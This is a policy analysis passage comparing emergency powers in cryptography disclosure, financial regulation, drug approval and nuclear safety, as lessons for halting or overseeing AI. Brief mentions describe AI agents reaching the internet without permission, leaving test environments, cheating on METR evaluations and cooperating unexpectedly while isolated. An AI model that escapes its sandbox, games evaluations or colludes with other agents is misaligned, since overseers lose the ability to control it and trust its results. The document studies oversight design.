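VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

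The pause also began at least six weeks before the agencies' public warning. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google stopped in November. Anthropic had been waiting since October and had lost nearly two months by December 6, which puts the start of the pause in the first half of October. If the government first heard of the problem during the summer, it waited at least ten weeks to warn the public.

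However, the companies may have reported only general progress in the summer and specific weaknesses later. They say they found the weaknesses "in recent months" and reported them "promptly", but are withholding the exact dates. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how long either company held a finding before reporting it, or how long the government took to respond.

The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies expected, so the government seems to have had the final say on the date. The joint statement doesn't name anyone who made these decisions or mention either company's board. The public also doesn't know which standards are affected, how serious the weaknesses are, or whether the NSA already knew about them. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to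 secrecy.

The terms of the pause are unclear too. Anthropic published its lattice papers while it was reportedly waiting for permission to continue. It may have finished that work before October, or the pause may not have covered it.

### Why the public response took only days

Anthropic showed its lattice results to the review group and the government before publishing them. The group could assess the papers while they were still private, so readers did not have to wait weeks for an expert opinion. The assessment appears to be the group's first public statement, so the group has little track record. But NIST and the NSA have employed cryptographers for decades, and they could recognize the importance of a mathematical result much faster than Services Australia's staff could recognize a new kind of break-in.

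The companies could also follow the established practice of coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw first tells the people who can fix it, and they agree on when to tell the public. Security researchers have long done this for software, usually publishing the details after the manufacturer has released a fix. Fixing encryption standards takes years, so the agencies and companies warned the public while keeping the details secret.

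Computer-checked proofs probably saved reviewers time on the published results. Anthropic's proofs are in the formal language Lean, so reviewers did not have to search long arguments for mistakes. They still had to confirm that the formal statements matched Anthropic's claims and judge what the results meant for real systems. It isn't known whether the unpublished discoveries have similar proofs.

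The existing replacement plan probably helped most. In the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (August 2023), US agencies were already urging organizations to prepare. NIST published its first three finished standards a year later, after a decade of work, according to CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026). In June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting deadlines for the switch.

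In December, officials only had to tell people to hurry, because a remedy had already been chosen and tested and nobody needed persuading that the old standards had to go. That advice was sensible even if the new discoveries proved less serious than officials feared. Without a replacement, they would have faced a much harder choice between keeping quiet and alarming people who could do nothing.

However, Soghoian warns that a panicked switch could cost far more than a planned one and take important systems offline. Vague official statements make a rushed switch more likely, because an organization that doesn't know which standards are weak can't tell which systems to upgrade first. NIST (2026) recommended starting with "high-risk and critical applications and systems" but, as Soghoian points out, named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries.

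### Years to carry out the decision

The guidance protects nobody until organizations replace their encryption. As of early December, the deadlines and plans ranged from a few weeks to nine years away.

| Who must switch | By when |
|---|---|
| Buyers of new equipment for US national security systems | January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, under their own plans | First half of 2027 |
| The most important systems covered by the June order | 2030 for exchanging keys, 2031 for digital signatures |
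| All US federal agencies | 2035 |

The January deadline predates the discoveries, as Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years, so well-funded companies can evidently move much faster than they had planned. NIST will also propose earlier dates for retiring the old standards. But an organization first has to find every place where it uses the old encryption, and CipherWatch reported in April that most had not listed these places. Some must also replace hardware. The NSA once estimated that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems, according to *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* (Tom's Hardware).

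Delay is especially costly because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. The old encryption therefore has to last for

years until the switch + years the data must stay secret

If a hospital switches to new encryption in 5 years and its records must stay private for 20, the old encryption on the last records it sends before switching has to hold until 25 years from now. Switching a year earlier would shorten this by a year, but would not protect records that someone has already copied.

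Secrecy is unlikely to last that long. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that China's AI models are only 90 days behind America's. If so, Chinese researchers might match the American models of mid-October and find the same weaknesses by mid-January 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI finish replacing their own encryption. That date is pessimistic, because people would still have to direct a comparable model at the right problem, and turning a mathematical weakness into a usable attack may take much more computing power.

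### The dispute over pausing research

News of the pause emerged gradually through reports by The Information, The New York Times, Axios and Reuters, which Constantin (2026) traces in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) states that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request as of December 4. The joint statement the next day announced restrictions on access to the findings but no pause, and VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. The publicly known basis for the pause was a request, since the government has no general legal power to halt such research.

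The NSA is also considering longer-term measures that could require researchers to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, let the agency see important findings first, and make companies stop customers from using AI to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. Clearance rules would be the strictest US limits on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs.

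VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. On December 8 the NSA said foreign spies were "actively targeting" the companies' technology and staff, and that it was helping to protect them, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026). The agency also said it was "not slowing down advances in technology", which is hard to reconcile with Reuters' account of three companies at a standstill.

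Altman said in a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct this research and "who sees what when". Yet in a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic defended continued testing, which lets them learn before release what their models can do and gives defenders time to act.

The statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Soghoian similarly told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

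A pause can prevent theft, since spies can't steal a result that nobody has found, but it can't prevent independent discovery abroad. Its value therefore depends on whether China would get a result sooner by stealing it or by finding it. It also depends on how much defenders could do with the result. Suppose a finding is worth some benefit to them if it stays secret and causes some loss if spies steal it. Research is worth continuing if the chance of theft is below

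benefit ÷ (benefit + loss)

Finding another weakness in an old standard might add little, because officials have already told everyone to stop using it. If the benefit is 2 and the loss is 50, the limit is 2 ÷ 52, or about 4%. Finding a flaw in a new standard before the world adopts it could be worth 40, which raises the limit to 40 ÷ 90, or about 44%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a pause on all cryptography research is too broad. The NSA has a better case for restricting the search for weaknesses in old standards than for stopping tests of their replacements.

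A long pause also uses up time that defenders may need. Two months is two-thirds of a 90-day lead, although a pause in one field does not stop American models from improving in general. Clearance rules could do more lasting damage. The companies employ many foreign experts, so they would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said some cryptographers might lose access to their own results.

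The proposed "first look" is contentious because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, so it might want to exploit a weakness before the public learns of it. VandeHei considers its involvement sensible and describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Soghoian would rather have NIST speak for the government, and have cryptographers briefed and free to discuss the briefings publicly. Outsiders could then check the official assurances, but more people would know where the weaknesses were while most systems still had them.

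## Financial regulators: trading halts and weekend bank rescues

US officials could respond to the cryptography findings within days partly because they had already chosen a replacement. Financial regulators depend on similar preparation because a market can crash or a bank can run out of cash before a committee can meet. Stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, and bank regulators have legal powers they can use over a weekend.

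### How a trading halt works

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force argued that planned trading halts would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges adopted the first rules for these halts in 1988. The current rules compare the S&P 500 index with its closing value the day before.

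| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | All US stock and stock-option trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

A computer checks the index every second. No one has to escalate or deliberate during a crash, because the exchanges and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled the rule for halting trading years earlier.

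The exchanges needed several attempts to find suitable thresholds, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). In October 1997, the first halt came after a fall of only 4.5%, and a second closed the market early at about 7%. Regulators and exchanges agreed that neither fall justified a halt, so they raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. In May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% and recovered within minutes, without reaching the 10% threshold. The exchanges then chose the present levels.

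In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the 7% rule halted trading on four days. On March 16, it took effect one second after the market opened. Each time, the New York Stock Exchange had opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index reached the threshold. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading, and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt.

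The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades contracts on the future value of the index, had to halt trading manually after hearing the news on the call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to calm the market without doing harm. Prices fell further after all four halts, but second-to-second price swings soon became smaller. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges also found that selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Both studies come from the industry that runs the halts, and neither could observe how the market would have behaved on those four days without them.

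### China's four-day experiment

China started a similar system on January 4, 2016. A 5% fall in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market closed early on the first day and again on January 7, when it was open for less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the system that night.

The rule may have hastened the selling it was meant to interrupt. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day. Investors who might need cash therefore had a reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, which pushed prices toward the second threshold. The 1997 halts in New York had raised the same concern. But Chinese investors were also worried about the economy and the currency that week, so it is hard to tell how much of the selling the rule caused.

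In 2016, members of an SEC advisory committee cited China when they proposed raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%. The MWCB Working Group later rejected the idea. On March 11, 2020, the index fell just over 6% and turned back before reaching 7%. It did not go on to fall 13% on any of the four halt days. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which closes the market for the day. The index has never reached that threshold under these rules.

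A similar problem could arise in AI. If companies expected regulators to freeze new training runs once a risk measure reached a published level, they might hurry to start runs just before the freeze. A short freeze would give them less reason to hurry than a long one.

### Silicon Valley Bank's last two days

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits for technology startups and had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise capital.

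The next day, Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, almost a quarter of its deposits, according to California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI, 2023). The bank's managers expected to lose over $100 billion more on Friday. When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days. Roughly every 14 minutes, Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to take out as much as Washington Mutual's had withdrawn in an average day.

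California closed the bank on Friday morning. The two-page *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023) bears the name of one official, Commissioner Clothilde Hewlett. It cites a negative cash balance of about $958 million and finds that the bank was short of cash, insolvent and operating unsafely. State law already allowed the commissioner to take possession of a bank on those grounds.

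The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000, took over Silicon Valley Bank and moved the insured money to a new bank, as Banking Exchange reported in *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank*. But most of the deposits were above the limit. Regulators feared that customers with large deposits at other banks would start withdrawing them on Monday.

### Who had to approve the guarantee

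The FDIC normally has to deal with a failed bank in whatever way costs its insurance fund least, even if large depositors lose money. A 1991 law allows an exception if doing so would seriously harm the economy or financial stability (section 13(c)(4)(G) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2024), the Treasury Secretary decides whether to use the exception, in consultation with the President. At least two-thirds of each of the FDIC's and Federal Reserve's boards must first recommend it in writing.

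By Sunday evening they had all agreed. In a joint statement reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023), the agencies promised that customers would have all their money on Monday. They gave the same guarantee to customers of Signature Bank, which had also failed. The Federal Reserve separately opened an emergency lending program for other banks under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. Banks owed about $74 billion under the program by April 19, according to *Bank Regulation*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

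So many approvals might have caused weeks of delay, but the law specified who had to agree and what findings they had to make, and everyone had to decide before business opened on Monday. Regulators had about two days because closing the bank had stopped withdrawals there and most other banks did little business over the weekend. AI agents work through weekends, so a regulator would have to stop them first to get a similar amount of time.

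The government already had the legal power, the insurance fund and a way to recover the cost through a special charge on banks, described in WilmerHale's *Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC Take Actions to Protect Bank Depositors* (2023). The bank, however, did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022 and did not have suitable collateral in place. On March 9, regulators helped it try to move collateral, but it still could not make its payments. The Federal Reserve thought better arrangements would probably not have saved the bank, although they could have made its failure more orderly.

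### Sixteen months of warnings

The Federal Reserve's April 28, 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified many of the bank's faults long before the run but had not made the bank fix them. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

Bank supervisors have a series of increasingly strong measures, often called an escalation ladder. With Silicon Valley Bank, they moved slowly through the early steps and never issued the formal orders that come before closure.

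| Measure | What the supervisor does | When it was used on Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Points out a weakness | Interest rate risk, in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations |
| Formal finding | Requires the bank to fix a fault, sometimes immediately | Six findings on access to cash, November 2, 2021 |
| Lower rating | Declares the bank less than satisfactory | August 17, 2022 |
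| Memorandum of understanding | Agrees on a list of repairs with the bank | Still a draft on March 10, 2023 |
| Closure | Takes control of the bank | March 10, 2023 |

More than sixteen months passed between the six findings and the closure. Supervisors considered a lower rating in fall 2021 but decided they lacked enough support, because an earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. The memorandum took more than seven months to draft. Several agencies and legal teams had to review it, and they waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything.

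Delegating a decision saves little time if the people given the authority feel obliged to ask first. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had delegated authority to issue ratings, but its staff usually sought agreement from the Federal Reserve Board's staff in Washington, who also graded San Francisco's work. Supervisors told the reviewers that policymakers had pressed them to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof.

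The supervisors were also slow to recognize how serious the problems were. From July 2022, the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a loss of funding. Its managers responded partly by making the test assumptions less conservative. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational", although the shortfall broke a regulation and they should have ordered the bank to fix it immediately.

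Acting in November 2021 would probably have been much cheaper. Interest rates had not yet risen, so the bank could have sold long-term bonds with smaller losses. By the time it received the lower rating in August 2022, the same sale would have meant admitting large losses, and such an admission set off the run the following March. Waiting had started to make the sale more costly long before anyone treated the matter as an emergency.

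An earlier order might not have gone far enough, because the November findings concerned access to cash rather than the bonds. But the Federal Reserve had reason to expect such delays. According to its review, internal studies after the 2008 crisis had already criticized supervisors for reaching consensus slowly and for recognizing risks without acting on them. The Federal Reserve never formally completed those studies.

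### Credit Suisse and the power nobody wanted to use

Swiss authorities arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to its rival UBS on Sunday, March 19, nine days after Silicon Valley Bank closed. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its broad powers. It never used the strongest of them, and afterward it said that it needed stronger powers.

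A supervisor has good reason to hesitate before using its strongest power, withdrawing a bank's license, because this closes the bank and a mistake would do enormous and permanent damage. The rule for stopping without asking would require the supervisor to be almost certain that the bank was failing. By then, customers may have reached the same conclusion. So FINMA could have had good reasons to wait and still have waited too long.

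Supervisors need intermediate measures that they can justify using on weaker evidence, such as requiring a bank to hold more cash or stop growing. Drawing on research into regulation, Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a warning has little force if its recipient knows an order will never follow. An AI regulator that could only ban a model or write a letter might have the same difficulty. The power to require a week's pause could let it act before it was sure.

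### What AI lacks

Trading halts depend on a number that everyone accepts. An S&P company calculates the index continuously from public prices, and the exchanges have no say in the result. An exchange could not use a circuit breaker if its staff disagreed widely over how far prices had fallen. AI has no agreed number that corresponds to a 7% fall in the index. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for instance, differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating.

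Some AI events are easier to count, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission or a monitor going offline. These could trigger a halt, but counting them would not reveal a dangerous ability that a model had not yet used. The other triggers that companies propose have their own problems. Silicon Valley Bank's test assumptions show the risk of letting a company calculate the figure used to decide whether it must halt.

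A 15-minute trading halt does little harm if it proves unnecessary. Pausing a training run can be similar, because engineers can save their progress and resume later. But a trading halt covers every exchange, so nobody gains by continuing. Chicago kept trading for only a minute after the other markets stopped, while the rivals of an AI company that pauses alone may have weeks to overtake it.

The bank guarantee was harder to reverse, since regulators could not withdraw it days later without restarting the panic. They limited its scope to two banks instead. Emergency powers over AI could have similar limits, covering one model or one kind of activity for a fixed number of days.

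In both financial cases, legal authority existed before the emergency. According to Mondaq's *Market Disruption and US Exchange Developments*, the SEC can also suspend all trading for up to 90 days unless the President objects. This power covers situations that the automatic rule does not. The US government has no comparable general power over AI training. But authority can begin as an agreement. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their shared clearing house examine members and expel those that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this history to support their proposed contract for AI companies.

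People also have to be available and practiced. The exchanges test their halts four times a year. In 2019, preparations for one test revealed that the main exchanges had different plans for reopening after a 20% fall, so they agreed on a common procedure in March 2020. Rehearsing a halt at an AI company could expose similar gaps. AI companies are letting in embedded evaluators, modeled partly on bank examiners, but examiners watched Silicon Valley Bank closely and still acted too slowly.

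US law requires the GAO to review every use of the exception that protected depositors. A later law, described in the Congressional Research Service's 2026 update, also requires a failed bank's regulator to report on its own supervision. After the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, OpenAI chose which investigators to admit and what they could publish.

### The price of acting quickly

The guarantee could make the next crisis more likely. The GAO warns of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Suppose a company keeps $10 million in a bank with a 2% chance of failing, and would lose 10% of its uninsured money if the bank failed. Its expected loss is

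0.02 × 0.10 × $9,750,000 = $19,500

so paying $5,000 for a check of the bank's finances could be worthwhile. If the company thinks there is a 90% chance of a government rescue, the expected loss falls to $1,950 and it has little reason to check. AI companies might likewise take more risks in training if they trusted an automatic shutdown to catch any problem, or expected a government to deal with the damage.

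The exception cost about $16.7 billion, which other banks had to cover although they had no vote on the decision. ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2025) reports that the auditors concluded the guarantee likely prevented further instability. But the GAO could not say how banks would have fared without it, so the benefit is much less certain than the cost.

Accountability for the slow supervision was weaker still. In 2022, while the San Francisco team was building its case against the bank, the Board's staff rated its supervision of large banks "Strong". The Federal Reserve then investigated itself and partly blamed looser rules adopted after 2018. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* accepts much of the self-criticism but blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases instead of the looser rules. Under either explanation, supervisors could still have waited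 too long. The central bank's inspector general separately found that supervisors did not downgrade the bank until August 2022, despite the known weaknesses (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

Regulators also tend to write rules for the last crisis. After 2008, the toughest supervision applied to the largest banks, which did not include Silicon Valley Bank. A standard measure made its deposits look stable because it did not count how many belonged to a small, closely connected group of technology firms and investors. Social media helped these customers withdraw their money together. An AI rule modeled on the Hugging Face breach could similarly miss a model that does damage with permissions it already has, even if the rule reliably stops agents that leave a test environment.

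## Drug and nuclear safety regulators: emergency powers and immediate shutdowns

Supervisors let Silicon Valley Bank keep operating for sixteen months while they built a case against it. In the United States, a drug company has to justify approval of a drug before selling it, and a utility needs a license before it starts a reactor. A slow regulator in these fields therefore usually delays the use of a product rather than letting a danger continue. Both fields still need emergency powers, because patients can die waiting for a drug and a licensed reactor can fail within minutes.

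### The drug default and its exceptions

A company generally cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, based on well-controlled trials showing that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The first trial in people can begin without explicit approval if the company sends the FDA its plans and the agency raises no objection within 30 days.

The FDA can block a trial from starting or halt one under way with an order called a clinical hold. The grounds include an unreasonable risk of injury and too little information to judge the risk. Unless patients are in immediate danger, the FDA division reviewing the drug first tries to settle the matter with the company. The division's head can give the order by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. Restarting is much slower than stopping, because the company cannot resume until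 the FDA agrees, and the agency may take up to 30 days to answer the company's complete reply to the hold.

Since 2004, the FDA has also been able to issue emergency use authorizations, which allow unapproved products, or new uses of approved ones, during a declared emergency. JURIST's *FDA revokes emergency use authorization for 2 medications to treat COVID-19* (2020) describes the legal test. The FDA must conclude that "it is reasonable to believe" the product may be effective, a far lower standard than approval requires. The likely benefits must also outweigh the risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. The FDA can revoke the authorization if the product no longer meets these conditions.

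### Three weeks for a vaccine

Pfizer and BioNTech applied for an emergency authorization of their COVID-19 vaccine on November 20, 2020. The FDA granted it on December 11, a day after its outside advisers voted 17–4 in favor (Mezher, 2020, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*). According to the health magazine POZ, the companies had produced vaccine candidates within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January. The FDA's review took three weeks, about 6% of the eleven months between the sequence and the authorization.

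The FDA could review the Covid-19 vaccine application quickly because it had set its standards in advance. In June 2020 it announced that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective, and in October that it expected two months of follow-up on at least half of the volunteers. When the results arrived, reviewers could check them against these published criteria without having to debate what the criteria should be.

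Pfizer and BioNTech also had good evidence from a trial of more than 43,000 people. BioPharm International's *First COVID-19 Vaccine Heads to US Patients* (2020) reports that two months of data showed the vaccine to be safe and 95% effective. The companies had agreed in July to supply the US government. Carrying out a decision often adds months of delay, but the first doses left for the states on December 13, two days after the decision.

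The shorter follow-up meant that the FDA had less safety evidence when it authorized the vaccine. If about 21,500 volunteers received the vaccine and none suffered a particular side effect, the arithmetic used earlier for failed attacks on a model gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 21,500, or about one person in 7,000. Rarer harms could easily go unnoticed. In June 2021, after millions of vaccinations, the FDA added a warning about rare cases of heart inflammation. It still required the remaining evidence before granting full approval that August.

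### Hydroxychloroquine, March to June 2020

On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorized two malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, for hospitalized COVID-19 patients who could not take part in clinical trials, according to Science News' *The FDA has canceled emergency use of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19*. President Trump had promoted the drugs, but the evidence consisted mainly of laboratory results and small, poorly controlled studies.

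The request came from BARDA, a government agency that develops medicines for emergencies. Its former director, Rick Bright, later objected that some of the imported doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected. The FDA replied that it had sampled and tested those drugs, according to the Associated Press article *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020).

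On June 5, a large British trial reported that hydroxychloroquine had not reduced deaths among hospital patients. On June 15, BARDA asked the FDA to withdraw the emergency authorization for hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, and the FDA (2020) did so the same day, 79 days after granting it. The agency said new information, including trial results, had changed BARDA's view of the drugs (Mezher, 2020, *FDA revokes EUA for hydroxychloroquine, chloroquine*). It also cited safety risks, including heart problems. Critics had accused the FDA of putting politics ahead of science (The Nation Thailand, 2020, *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump*).

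The vaccine and the malaria drugs faced the same legal test, which was loose enough to admit both. The FDA had published a stricter standard for the vaccine months ahead, which made it harder to press for an exception, but it had no such standard for the malaria drugs. Treating patients outside trials also produced little useful evidence, because doctors had no comparison group to show whether the drug had helped.

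In the FDA's defense, doctors could already prescribe hydroxychloroquine for unapproved uses, so the authorization mainly released government stocks and gave the treatment an official endorsement. The FDA also revoked the authorization only ten days after the trial result, but it had relied on British researchers for that result. If an AI regulator allowed an early release, for example so that defenders could use a model to find software flaws, it would need to arrange a study that could show the decision was wrong.

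### Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its fuel still gave off heat. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the flow of cooling water, and much of the core melted.

The five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally decided together, but they learned little of what was happening during the accident. According to *Three Mile Island*, a history of the accident, the NRC's response center had no dedicated telephone line to the plant. When a call came through, staff put the receiver on a chair and gathered around to listen. At about 1:45 p.m., a senior official told two commissioners that the reactor seemed to be stabilizing. By 4:00 p.m., another expert, Victor Stello, feared that water no longer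 covered part of the core. He telephoned the plant to say so but did not persuade the operators.

That afternoon, the commissioners debated a press release. One worried that it used the word "accident" twice, and they agreed to remove the second use. They had no reliable facts about the core, and the wording was something they could decide.

Two days later, the NRC's staff acted without them. At about 8:00 a.m. on March 30, while operators were releasing gas to relieve pressure, a helicopter measured radiation of 1,200 millirems (a unit of dose) per hour 130 feet above the plant's exhaust stack. The reading at the edge of the site was 14 millirems per hour. At the response center, an official working from a mistaken report had just estimated that a planned release would produce 1,200 millirems per hour on the ground at the gate. News of the helicopter measurement arrived moments later, and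 the matching number seemed to confirm his estimate.

Harold Denton, who led the NRC's reactor office, could not reach the commissioners, and the staff decided not to wait. At about 9:15 a.m., fifteen minutes after the center first heard of the measurement, an NRC official advised Pennsylvania to evacuate people up to ten miles downwind. Nobody had checked with the NRC's own team at the plant. That team and the state's radiation experts were furious.

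Only Governor Dick Thornburgh could order an evacuation. He knew that moving so many people in a panic could kill some of them, so he asked for more information. He later advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. According to the Washington Post, the NRC chairman said he and Thornburgh were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions."

The NRC's commissioners were too slow to take part, but the staff's quick decision was worse than no decision. The staff could have learned from one call to the plant that the reading was taken above the stack and was about 86 times the level at the boundary. Thornburgh could catch the mistake because his authority did not depend on the NRC and he could ask other people.

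### Emergency authority for one person

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. In his response, Carter said that the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must be able to act for the whole NRC in an emergency. Section 3 of *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* made that change by transferring to the chairman all of the NRC's functions in an emergency at a particular licensed facility, such as declaring the emergency, issuing orders and advising the public. The chairman can delegate these powers to another commissioner or to staff.

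The other commissioners kept control of general policy, which the chairman must follow even in an emergency. The chairman must keep them informed as far as conditions allow and give them a full report afterward. In *Message of the President*, Carter (1980) told Congress that the commission would also approve plans for various contingencies in advance. These standing emergency procedures set out in writing who acts, what signal prompts them to act, and by when they must do so. This arrangement let the whole commission deliberate when there was time and left urgent action to one person. Carter added that the public could hold a single individual accountable.

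An unsigned paper in the NRC's files warned that the plan would often let the chairman act "without regard to" the other members' wishes. GAO was more favorable. In *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980*, it wanted a stronger chairman for daily operations but considered a commission better at deciding policy.

The critics' worry later proved reasonable when, after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, other commissioners complained that chairman Gregory Jaczko had used emergency powers without clearly telling them. The U.S. Code's *Notification and reports by Chairman* now requires the chairman to notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees within a day of starting to use the powers. The notice adds accountability without delaying the action.

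Two other changes addressed the flow of information, which had been the larger problem in 1979. Congress required instant voice links between every reactor and the NRC. The reorganization plan lets any NRC employee go directly to the commissioners if a critical safety problem is not getting proper attention, while OpenAI's directors lacked a comparable channel in 2023.

### How a reactor shuts down now

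Reactor owners and the NRC have several ways to act, and the fastest involve no regulator at all.

| Measure | Who acts | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid shutdown, or "scram" | Automatic protection system or an operator in the control room | Seconds |
| Breach of a written operating limit | Plant staff, who must repair the fault or shut down | Hours to days, depending on the limit |
| Departure from the license in an emergency | Plant staff, with a licensed senior operator's approval | Immediately |
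| Order effective at once | NRC | When issued; the owner can contest it afterward |

A nuclear reactor operator who sees something alarming can shut down the reactor without asking the company's management. A needless shutdown costs the owner electricity sales, but the reactor can normally restart, so there is good reason to give operators this authority.

A nuclear plant's license includes written operating limits, called technical specifications, many of which concern safety equipment. If a backup pump fails, for instance, staff have a fixed time to repair it. If they miss the deadline, or face a situation the limits do not cover, a standard rule gives them one hour to start shutting down the reactor, even if nobody has proved that an accident is coming. For a common type of reactor, the nuclear reaction must have stopped within seven hours, and the reactor must be cold within 37.

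Because license limits cannot anticipate every emergency, staff at a nuclear plant may depart from them when they must act immediately to protect the public and see no adequate way to do so within the license. They do not need permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but they have an hour to report what they did.

The NRC can also order a shutdown. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The NRC could act on evidence about the operators even though no instrument had shown a fault in the reactors. The first of the plant's two reactors did not restart until 1989. After such an order, the owner can ask for a hearing and can challenge the order's immediate effect by arguing that the evidence amounts to mere suspicion.

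### Reports within one, four or eight hours

eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (2026) sets deadlines much shorter than those for AI companies, which run from one day to 15.

- **One hour:** a declared emergency, or an emergency departure from the plant's technical specifications.
- **Four hours:** the start of a shutdown that those limits require, or most unplanned scrams.
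- **Eight hours:** a serious weakening of the plant's safety barriers, or a fault that could have disabled a vital safety function.

Plant staff must report an event by telephone to the NRC's operations center and keep a line open if asked. During the event, they must also immediately report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". A similar duty would have given OpenAI's on-call staff a reason to call someone in June 2026, because they did not understand why isolated agents were cooperating.

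The NRC wants immediate reports so that it can act to protect the public or answer public concern, but some reports serve neither purpose. *Proposed Rule*, a 2024 staff paper by Furstenau, suggested dropping categories of nonemergency report that were unimportant to safety or needed no prompt action. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a broader September 2026 proposal that would also update these reporting requirements. Dropping categories is sensible if it means fewer trivial calls for duty officers, but a category that looks trivial may contain the first sign of a larger fault.

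### The two systems compared

| | Drugs | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No sale without approval; a trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects | No operation without a license; a licensed reactor runs until it breaches a limit |
| Burden of proof | The company must show safety and effectiveness; "reasonable to believe" is enough in an emergency | The owner must show that the plant meets its limits; the NRC needs adequate evidence for an immediate order |
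| Who acts first | Usually the company or trial staff, then an FDA division | Automatic equipment or control-room operators |
| How people correct errors | New trials, warnings, revocation | Repair and restart, hearings, revised limits |

Who acts first depends on how much time there is to decide. A harmful drug injures patients one at a time, over weeks or months, so a regulator can often still prevent most of the damage. A reactor operator may have only minutes, so the operator has to act before the regulator can. AI needs regulators who can stop a release and operators who can shut down running agents without waiting for a regulator.

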